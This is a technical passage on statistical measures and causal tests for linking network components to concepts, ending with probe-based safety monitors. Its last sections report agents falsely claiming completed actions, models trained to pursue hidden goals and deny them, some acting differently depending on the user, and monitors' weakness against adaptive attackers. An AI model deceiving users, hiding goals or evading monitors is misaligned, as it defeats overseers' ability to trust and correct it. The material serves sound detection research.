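| Pearson's r² | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
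| Chatterjee's ξ, sorted by concept | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| MIC | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Mutual information and ξ give the two units about the same score when there is a lot of noise, but none of the measures in the table does when there is little. Distance correlation behaves much like Pearson's r. With no noise, its score is 1 for the line and 0.89 for the switch.

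The switch can't have more than 1 bit of mutual information because its activity only reflects whether x is above 0.5. The line has no such limit, and its mutual information keeps rising as the noise falls. MIC instead scores the switch higher, because a two-column grid captures everything about the switch and has a divisor of 1. On the line, a two-column grid misclassifies points near the boundary, and finer grids have larger divisors.

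Mutual information is self-equitable in all four cases, but the two units can still have different scores, because self-equitability only compares x with f(x) for one unit. It doesn't compare a unit whose f(x) takes a range of values with one whose f(x) takes only two.

In *Weak Equitability of Dependence Measure*, Jiang, Liu and Ding (2015) found a similar gap in simulations of 21 functions, using 1,000 points and an R² of about 0.91. Mutual information was between 1 and 1.21 nats for 17 of the functions. One of the four exceptions was a sigmoid that is almost a step between two values, and mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats for a pure step of that kind.

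Reshef's group used a similar sigmoid in only two of its twelve models, because in the others every measure did poorly on steep functions. In those two models the points were spread along the curve, so about half fell on the steep part, where x is between 0.49 and 0.51. If the concept's values were evenly spread, only 2 percent of the points would fall there. MICe's success in 32 of 36 settings is therefore weak evidence about units that switch.

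### Yes/no labels

Most concept labels are yes or no, and for these much of the dispute disappears. A function of a 0/1 label only assigns one activation to 0 and another to 1, so every such function is a straight line and Pearson's r² equals R². The impossibility proof fails too, because an invertible function of a two-valued variable just shifts and rescales it, which leaves R² unchanged. (Pearson's r still misses a concept that changes only the spread of the activity.)

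Shape still matters when predicting the label from the activity, since the concept may occur at the top of the activity range or in the middle. Whatever the shape, Chatterjee's ξ, computed with the data sorted by activity, converges to the share of the label's variance that the activity accounts for. This share equals R² when f is the concept's probability at each activation. So for yes/no labels, ξ is perfectly equitable in the original sense, provided the noise averages to zero. Its drawback is the low power described earlier.

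With a two-valued label and unlimited data, MIC equals the mutual information in bits, which is 0.044 for our example unit. This is because no grid needs more than two rows, so MIC divides the mutual information by log₂ 2, which is 1. On a finite sample, searching for the best grid lines adds to the upward bias from binning.

The remaining problem is comparing concepts with different base rates, and an interpretable interval shows how large it is. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in each class, and r is 0.3. The AUC is then 0.67 if the concept is present on half the tokens, but 0.99 if it is present on 1 percent. Mutual information in bits has the same problem. A score of 0.08 bits is nearly perfect for a concept on 1 percent of tokens, but for a concept on half of them, a unit that is right two times out of three can reach the same score.

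Dividing the mutual information by the label's entropy gives every perfect detector a score of 1. Reshef and colleagues considered a similar division for MIC but rejected it because it makes the score jump. A perfect detector's score stays at 1 as the concept gets rarer, then drops to 0 when the concept disappears.

In a finite sample, this makes scores for very rare concepts unreliable. If a concept occurs on one token out of 10,000, and 10,000 unrelated units are each active on 160 tokens, about 160 of those units will be active on the concept's token by chance. Each will appear to remove 41 percent of the uncertainty about the concept.

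## Chance, confounds and whether the model uses the component

When a researcher searches 10,000 units for one that tracks a concept, some unrelated units will score well by luck. Others will score well because they track something that usually accompanies the concept. Even a unit that tracks the concept may have no effect on the network's output. These three problems arise with every dependence measure, and each problem needs a separate check.

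### The permutation test

A *permutation test* estimates how high a unit would score if its activity were unrelated to the concept:

1. Compute the unit's score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, leave the activations as they are, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the second step B times.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (B + 1).

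The permutation test also works with biased measures, because scores from shuffled data have the same bias as the real score. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, the p-value is valid for any number of shuffles B, but it can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). The minimum is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

Shuffling labels across individual tokens assumes that every arrangement of the labels would be equally likely if label and activity were unrelated. Text violates this assumption because neighboring tokens share a language, a topic and an author. Suppose a text has 100 documents of 100 tokens each, and only one is in French. A unit that responds to poetry is active throughout two documents, including the French one, so it is active on all 100 French tokens. Token shuffles would produce an overlap of about 2 tokens and never anything near 100, so the unit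 would look like a French detector at any significance level. But a unit active throughout two randomly chosen documents would cover the French one 2 percent of the time.

The remedy is to shuffle whole documents, moving each document's sequence of labels intact to another document. This is simplest if all documents have the same length. In the example, it gives a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence is limited because there are only 100 ways to place the one French document's labels, so no unit could get a p-value below 0.01, even with more tokens from the same documents.

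### Correcting for the size of the search

At a significance level of 0.05, about 500 of 10,000 units unrelated to the concept will pass by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. A permutation test needs about 200,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that small.

The *max-statistic correction* needs far fewer shuffles. For each shuffle, the researcher scores every unit against the same shuffled labels and records only the highest score. A unit passes if its real score is higher than 95 percent of these maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent. If 10,000 unrelated units were each active on 160 of 10,000 independent tokens, the best of them would typically share 8 or 9 tokens with a concept that occurs on 100 tokens, while our example unit shares 80. A researcher who also searches many concepts has to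 take the maximum over all pairs of unit and concept.

A weak relationship can pass this test. For non-sparse units and 10,000 independent tokens, the cutoff for Pearson's r is about 0.046, or 0.2 percent of the variance. The highest-scoring unit's score is also too high on average, because chance helps determine which unit scores highest, so measuring the relationship's strength requires new inputs.

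### Significant neurons in a medical network

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. The search covered 2,304 neurons in 12 layers, on four tasks using emergency department records, with diagnosis codes as the concepts.

For each code, the neurons were ranked by estimated mutual information. A neuron's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the share of neurons that score at least as high. Its *selectivity* for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C codes. If those surprisals are independent and follow the distribution expected by chance, the p-value of a selectivity s is (1 − s)^(C − 1).

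They tested the best pair in each task and found significant results in two of the four:

| Task | Diagnosis code | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

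The ranking has almost no effect on these p-values. With N neurons, the smallest p-value a rank can have is 1/N. The correction multiplies this by 2NC, which gives 2C, so a rank can never be significant on its own. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome. Ranking also hides how strong the relationship is, because every code has a top-ranked neuron even if no neuron has any information about that code. The neuron for congenital malformations ranked only fifth for that code.

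The formula also assumes that the codes are independent of each other and that the neurons are too. But the codes are nested ("shock" is a subcategory of "signs and symptoms"), and many of the neurons share a layer. The two significant results are therefore tentative and need a test with fewer assumptions.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, ran such a test on a newer version of TabPFN. They replaced surprisal with normalized mutual information and used a real permutation test with the max-statistic correction. Each shuffle kept a visit's diagnosis codes together, which preserved the correlations between codes. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons were significant. Neither congenital malformations nor transport accidents appeared among the best pairs, but the team had also dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases, so it isn't clear which change explains their absence. They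 note that permutation tests only require samples to be exchangeable. Hospital visits come closer to this than tokens do, but they aren't fully exchangeable because some patients had more than one visit (the full training data contained 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients).

### Control tasks

A permutation test can't reveal that a unit or probe is tracking something other than the concept, because shuffling the labels breaks their relation to both. With words, the usual confound is the word's identity. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that memorizes each word's usual tag will predict parts of speech well, even if the layer has no information about grammar beyond which word it is.

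In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorizing words. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is a different quantity from Knauer and Rodner's selectivity.

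On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons had an accuracy of 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a gap of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons widened the gap to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, didn't reliably widen the gap.

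Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard baseline in 2026, but there are two objections. Pimentel and colleagues argue that control tasks look little like language, because giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes the real task a test of context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when probes were applied to an untrained network, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as on the probe, which makes layers harder to compare. For example, ELMo's second layer had 96.6 percent accuracy on the real task, slightly lower than the first layer, but a larger gap between real and control accuracy (31.4 points). The larger gap may mean that the second layer represents grammar better, or just that it makes individual words harder to recognize.

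A more direct way to rule out word identity is to shuffle labels only among occurrences of the same word. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They first removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 94 percent with real labels and 50 percent with shuffled ones. Word identity can't explain the difference because it is constant within each comparison. The same method works for any known confound, such as text length or topic, if each group of inputs matched on that confound includes some with the concept and some without.

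### Comparison with untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in a BERT language model with random weights. Several of the model's directions correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at an uncorrected significance level of 0.05.

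A correction for multiple comparisons removes those weak correlations, but some findings on untrained networks are well above chance because an untrained network can contain all the information in its input. For example, the average of random word vectors depends on which words are present, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. To find out what training contributed, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on untrained copies of the network, each with new random weights, instead of shuffling the labels as in the permutation test.

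The paper applied this test by comparing trained BERT with 100 untrained copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but the trained network was not significantly better than the untrained ones in any layer. The later layers showed an upward trend, and with only 1,000 sentences the test could have missed a modest advantage. For parts of speech, the trained network was significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the word vectors.

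Studies disagree about how well sparse autoencoders pass this check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from trained and untrained networks often got similar scores for how well a language model could explain them. *SAEBench* (2025) also found that these scores differed only slightly, but the trained network did clearly better when a few features were used to predict labeled concepts. Scores based on concept labels therefore seem to separate trained from untrained networks better than scores for whether a feature's top inputs suggest a plausible description.

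Researchers can also randomize the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest. The best single feature in these autoencoders predicted concepts about as well as the best one in a fully trained autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders also did about as well as fully trained ones on a test in which researchers edit the network's activity through individual features, so interventions need a random baseline as much as correlations do.

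### Ablation, patching and amnesic probing

Researchers test whether a network uses a component by changing the component's activity and measuring the effect on the output. *Ablation* replaces the activity with zero or with its average. *Patching* replaces it with the same component's activity on a different input. If patching in activity from a prompt without the concept lowers the probability of the correct answer, the component was necessary on that input. If patching activity from a prompt with the concept into one without it raises that probability, the component is sufficient for at least part of the effect.

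These methods need a component to change, but a probe may show that a concept is spread across a whole layer. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the concept from the layer instead. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the layer contains the concept.
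2. Remove the directions that distinguish inputs by the concept, and check that a new probe fails.
3. Measure how much worse the model does at its main task, such as predicting words.
4. Remove the same number of random directions, and check that this does less damage.
5. Add the correct labels back to the layer, and check that performance recovers.

The original method trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until classification fails. Mean projection, a newer method, removes one direction per category, based on the difference between the category's average activity and the average for the rest. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94 percent before any removal, with the words visible in the input.

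| Removed concept | Original method, 2021 | Random directions, 2021 | Original method, repeated | Random directions, repeated | Mean projection | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7% | 12% | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12% | 56% | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Broad parts of speech | 62% | 90% | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

In the replication, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases, so the drop could not be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. The original method had removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, and removing that many ruins the layer regardless of what they represent. Mean projection, a newer method, removed 41, and removing about that many random directions did almost no harm. LEACE, also newer, gave similar results and provably removes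 all linear information about the concept, though nonlinear information can remain.

With mean projection, adding the labels back brought accuracy to about 97 percent, higher than before the removal, probably because the correct labels are more reliable than the model's own information. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison with random directions.

### Kadir and colleagues' comparison of association and use

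In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured association and use for the same neurons in three Qwen and two Gemma language models. Each prompt contained a record with a website's name and IP address, then asked for one of them. Control prompts asked something else about the record, such as the website's category, or contained only a sum.

The team first ablated every attention head and patched the 50 with the largest effects. They kept up to 20 heads that mattered more for retrieving addresses than for the control questions. They then discarded heads whose activity led a probe to flag questions that merely used network vocabulary, leaving one to nine heads per model. A classifier trained on these heads' outputs detected address retrieval with 99.5 to 100 percent accuracy on held-out prompts.

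Next they ranked the neurons in these heads, where a "neuron" is one number in a head's output. One ranking used information gain, the mutual information between the label and the neuron's activity sorted into eight bins. The other used ablation, scoring each neuron by how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell when they set its activity to zero. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models. In three models the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in one they were in different heads.

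Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. The information-gain ranking compared address questions with sums, which differ in many ways besides retrieval. Many neurons could separate the two almost perfectly, so which one ranked first would be nearly arbitrary. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. In either case, the neuron with the most information about a label need not be the one whose removal most reduces the model's performance.

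They then built a detector from the top neuron in the ablation ranking and tested it, without retraining, on 500 internet address records from another source and 500 trivia questions:

| Model | AUC of one neuron, original data | AUC of one neuron, new data | AUC of the filtered heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
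| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

Three of the single-neuron detectors fell below chance, including two whose AUC had been near 1. An AUC of 0.285 means a trivia question scored higher than an address question 71 percent of the time. The only neuron that both rankings agreed on, in Qwen3.5-4B, fell from an AUC of 1.000 to 0.535. Both the records and the negative examples were new, so the results don't show which change caused the failures. The detectors that used whole heads held up much better.

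The whole-head detectors had an AUC of 1.000 on the original data, but before the filter they wrongly flagged every prompt that asked for a website's IP address without supplying a record, in all five models. After the filter, the rate fell to zero in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100 percent in both Gemma models. Every training prompt with an address question also contained a record, and no negative example asked for an address, so a detector could get a perfect score from the wording alone. No dependence measure computed on those prompts could have separated retrieval from wording, because that required prompts in which only one of the two was present.

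The opposite mismatch occurred when the team added a new field to the records, the number of seconds an entry stays valid. Patching the selected heads raised the probability of the correct number more than patching random heads did in all five models. The detectors, trained only on addresses, flagged 99 percent of these prompts in one model and none in another. The selected heads therefore affected the output even in the model where the detector flagged nothing. All these results come from a single run per model.

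### When other components take over

Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses. Suppose two heads each copy the IP address, and later layers need only one copy. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, but ablating both makes the model fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*. One example is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model compensate for an ablated one.

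Kadir and colleagues found signs of such redundancy. They ran a second search that ablated heads cumulatively, at each step adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. The resulting sets were just as important to the models but shared only 3 to 5 heads with the 20 from the first search, so neither search found the only set of heads responsible.

Cumulative ablation is one way to look for backups, although nobody can try every combination. Patching activity in is another, because a backup elsewhere doesn't stop a component from having an effect on a prompt that lacks the information. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the selected head's activity with activity from a control question lowered the log-probability of the correct address by 0.000. Patching its activity from an address question into the control question raised that log-probability by 1.22, which more than triples the probability,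 compared with 0.06 for a random head. Kadir and colleagues attribute the zero to the model's near-certainty about the answer, which left little room for a measurable effect. Redundancy could also explain it, but in either case this necessity test alone would have suggested that the head does nothing. The test changed the head's activity only at the last token, whereas the ablation originally used to select the head silenced it at every token. But patching can also overstate a component's role by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, so it shows what a component *can* do and not necessarily what it does on ordinary inputs.

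### A protocol from neutrino physics

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, combine these checks in a fixed sequence. Their network analyzes flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and summarizes each event in 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the summaries, then tested features in three stages, each with thresholds set in advance:

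1. **Association.** Rank the features by how well they separate events with and without a concept. A main candidate needs an AUC of at least 0.75. Test it again on separate events without adjusting anything.
2. **Selectivity.** Match events with and without the concept on five other properties, such as total light and number of light pulses, and recompute the AUC. Drop features that no longer separate the matched events.
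3. **Causal relevance.** Set the feature to zero, or write in values from other events, and measure the change in the output. The effect must exceed a minimum size, stand out from the effects of 20 control features that are active equally often, and be specific to the concept.

The analysis was also repeated with four separately trained autoencoders. The best feature, which was active on bright events with little noise, had an AUC of 0.91, and 0.79 in the strictest matched comparison. Yet setting it to zero increased the direction error by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the control features. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees.

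To check whether related features carried redundant information, the team removed all 194 features that became less active as events got noisier. The direction estimate still hardly changed with three of the four autoencoders. It changed by about 10 degrees with the fourth, because the removed features included one that this autoencoder needed to reconstruct the summary at all. Redundancy is a less likely explanation here than in a language model, since the direction head receives only the summary. However, the other 830 features may still have contained some information about brightness.

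The team also trained a second output network to predict the size of the direction error from the same frozen summary. Removing the bright-event feature raised the predicted error by about 36 percent, and removing all 194 features roughly doubled it. The ablation therefore removed enough to affect a network that relied on these features. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that "represented but not used" describes a relation between a representation and a particular task. A claim that a network ignores a concept has to specify which output it applies to.

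Another feature shows why the selectivity stage comes before ablation. Its average activity rose with the brightness of events, and setting it to zero increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. But it failed the selectivity tests, and either raising or lowering its activity made the estimates worse. It seems to keep the summary within the range that the direction head can process. Someone who checked only the average activity and the effect of ablation would have mistaken it for the network's measure of brightness.

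## Using a component as an alarm for dangerous behavior

A monitor uses a component's activity to judge inputs that nobody has labeled. While people use the network, the monitor scores each request or each step of a task and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Its main advantage is that it is cheap to run, because the probe reads activations that the network computes anyway. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. But a strong dependence between a component and a concept is not enough to predict how many of the alarms will be correct.

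### From a score to an alarm

Turning a unit or a probe into a monitor takes four steps:

1. Compute a score at every token, either the unit's activation or the probe's output.
2. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole request or task, for example by taking the average or the maximum.
3. Choose a threshold that only a small share of harmless inputs exceed. This share is the *false-positive rate*.
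4. Decide what an alarm triggers, such as a refusal, a check by a slower detector or a review by a person.

The labels used to develop an alarm determine what it detects. Some monitors are meant to detect a topic or request in the text, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack, and anyone who reads the text can label it. Others are meant to detect an intention or behavior of the network itself, such as deception. The text alone may not be enough to label these cases, because the same sentence can be a lie from one network and an honest answer from another.

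None of the monitors described below detects a *capability*, such as being able to write working attack software. A capability belongs to the network as a whole rather than to any single input, so there are no labels for each input to train on. A probe can recognize requests for attacks in a network that could not carry them out, and a capable network may receive no such request for months.

### How many alarms are right

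The probe in the earlier example, whose scores form two equally wide bell curves three standard deviations apart, has an AUC of 0.98. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it catches 75 percent of dangerous inputs.

If 1 percent of inputs are dangerous, 10,000 inputs produce 75 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 43 percent of the alarms are right. If one input in 10,000 is dangerous, a million inputs produce the same 75 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, and fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are right. In general, with base rate p, detection rate s and false-positive rate f, the share of correct alarms is

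precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

A higher threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more cases:

| False-positive rate | Dangerous inputs caught | Precision, 1 in 100 dangerous | Precision, 1 in 10,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 43% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 96% | 19% |

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At a base rate of one in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who checks only flagged inputs finds one dangerous input in every 134, instead of one in 10,000. A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged inputs. If the two detectors' errors were independent, 36 percent of the inputs flagged by both would be dangerous, but the pair would catch only 56 percent of all dangerous inputs. Real detectors often err on the same inputs, so the gain in precision is usually smaller.

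### What the dependence measures tell a designer

For this probe, Pearson's r is only 0.03 at a base rate of one in 10,000. Pearson's r is useful for choosing among candidate units on the same data, though it is not an error rate. It favors units whose activity is highest when the concept is present, which is what a simple threshold needs.

On version A of the example unit, a threshold of 5 catches 80 of the 100 tokens with the concept and raises no false alarms. On version B, any threshold low enough to catch even one of those 80 tokens also raises all 80 false alarms. Pearson's r reflects this difference, but mutual information doesn't, because flagging only activations near 0.5 would make B as good as A. A unit with high mutual information and a low r is therefore worth keeping but needs a different readout.

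Distance correlation and kernel scores are most useful for small groups of units. If a corrected score is clearly above zero and a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept. A low score for a whole layer is weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode the concept, since a linear probe may still detect it almost without error. Neither kind of score comes with a threshold or a false-positive rate.

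The AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including many that would produce more alarms than reviewers could check, and it failed the label tests for rare concepts. At deployment, the designer needs to know the detection rate at a false-positive rate the reviewers can handle, and the resulting precision at the expected base rate.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless inputs. If a detector flags none of 300 independent harmless inputs, a researcher can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 inputs, again with none flagged. The inputs should come from ordinary traffic, and the designer should measure the rate for the unit that reviewers will act on, such as a whole task. If an agent takes 100 steps per task, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent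 per step will raise an average of one false alarm per harmless task.

### Harmful requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short. Real prompts can be very long, so the team also tested the probes on requests embedded in large amounts of code, with more than 900,000 tokens on average for the harmless ones. The way a probe combined its token scores mattered a great deal:

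| How the probe combines token scores | Long attack requests missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of several maximums | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in a plain average. A maximum avoids this dilution, but every harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. The short windows are a compromise between the average and the maximum. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

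On short prompts, the window probe missed 8.6 percent of attack requests and flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary requests. It also flagged 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known breach happened. It thus distinguishes attacks from other requests on the same topic fairly well, but not completely. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 1.3 percent of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

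Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the error rates, counting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. If a million requests include 100 attacks, a percentage point is 10,000 false alarms or one missed attack, so this weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were more common, the same weights would treat a missed attack as equivalent to fewer false alarms.

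The strongest case is for using the probe as a first filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests, also missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. Its overall error was somewhat lower than the window probe's, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8 percent of requests, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

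The probe still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, and Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. They tested the probes only on user inputs, so the results don't show whether the model complied or would have helped the attacker.

### Deceptive reports by agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a mailbox or returning a purchase. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report honestly on what they did. Its 477 simulated tasks put the agent under pressure, such as an instruction from an authority, a broken file or a limit on searches. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

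A language model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and labeled the report deceptive if it would materially mislead the user. These labels describe the agent's behavior and don't show what it intended. The deception rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For the monitor, Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. They scored each run by the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote. Because GLM processed only the text from another model, the probes could detect signs of deception in the transcript but not those present only in the original agent's activations.

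The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979. A second detector, which raised an alarm if the probe for false claims, concealment or evasive wording did, had an AUC of 0.943. How many deceptive runs they caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
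| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The 18.9 percent detection rate is 7 of only 37 runs that contained false claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent. The false-positive rates count turns, while the detection rates count whole runs, which averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were spread randomly over the turns, a rate of 1 percent per turn would flag 15 percent of honest runs. They were probably concentrated in fewer runs. If the AUC of 0.979 compares whole runs, the strictest threshold can have flagged at most 2.6 percent of honest runs.

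The usefulness of such a probe depends on how often the agent it monitors deceives. Suppose it flagged 57 percent of deceptive runs and 2 percent of honest ones. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's deception rate, 90 percent of the flagged runs would be deceptive, but at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1.7 percent, only 33 percent would be. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks to put agents under pressure, so deception may well be rarer in ordinary use, which would make precision lower.

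### Lies that the text cannot reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for probes. It looks for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in which the context establishes the truth, for example through a tool result that the model then misreports. Half the transcripts contain a falsehood.

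The researchers tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, they added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They recorded the probe's score with the answer filled in as "No" and again as "Yes", then used the difference, which removes whatever the context contributes equally to both scores.

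In one set of scenarios, the best probe had a slightly higher AUC than the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning (0.987 compared with 0.977). But on the largest Qwen model, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onward than a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

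These detection rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the harmless steps of the test data, whereas in deployment the threshold has to be fixed in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. On longer tasks, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid too many false positives.

Probes can also distinguish a model's false denials of having a goal from true ones, which someone reading the text can't do because the words are the same. The researchers tested this on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Probes trained on FIBS achieved an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

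However, the main probe typically did no better than a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the simpler method. For one model, the probe's performance also depended heavily on the type of user. This model had learned to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of the corresponding denials to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense believes it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right, but an auditor who tested the model as a free user would have learned nothing about the goal.

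The labels may be wrong in other tests too. *Did you lie?* (2026) provides evidence that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If so, a missed "lie" may be a labeling error. In the case with an AUC of 0.63, the model was supposed to hide that it underperformed at mathematics. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behavior, which suggests that the model had not been aware of that behavior before.

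### One deception probe or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that deception is too varied for a single detector. They gave Gemma 2 9B true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained probes to tell which instruction the model had received. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of this instruction explained 71 percent of the variation in AUC, while the choice of layer and of statements each explained less than 3 percent.

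A probe with a generic instruction had an AUC of 0.984 on one of ten test sets and 0.374 on another. On the second set, it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Some truth probes similarly swap true and false in a new context. The probe also flagged harmless fiction. When the model was acting as a spokesperson for Boeing, the probe flagged a truthful answer that would have hurt the company. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified this answer correctly.

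The generic probe averaged 0.689 over the ten sets. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Some probes were aimed at particular kinds of deception, and choosing the best of these for each set raised the average to 0.797. That figure is too favorable because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test set. When they split each set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other only 45 percent of the time. On synthetic data, where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

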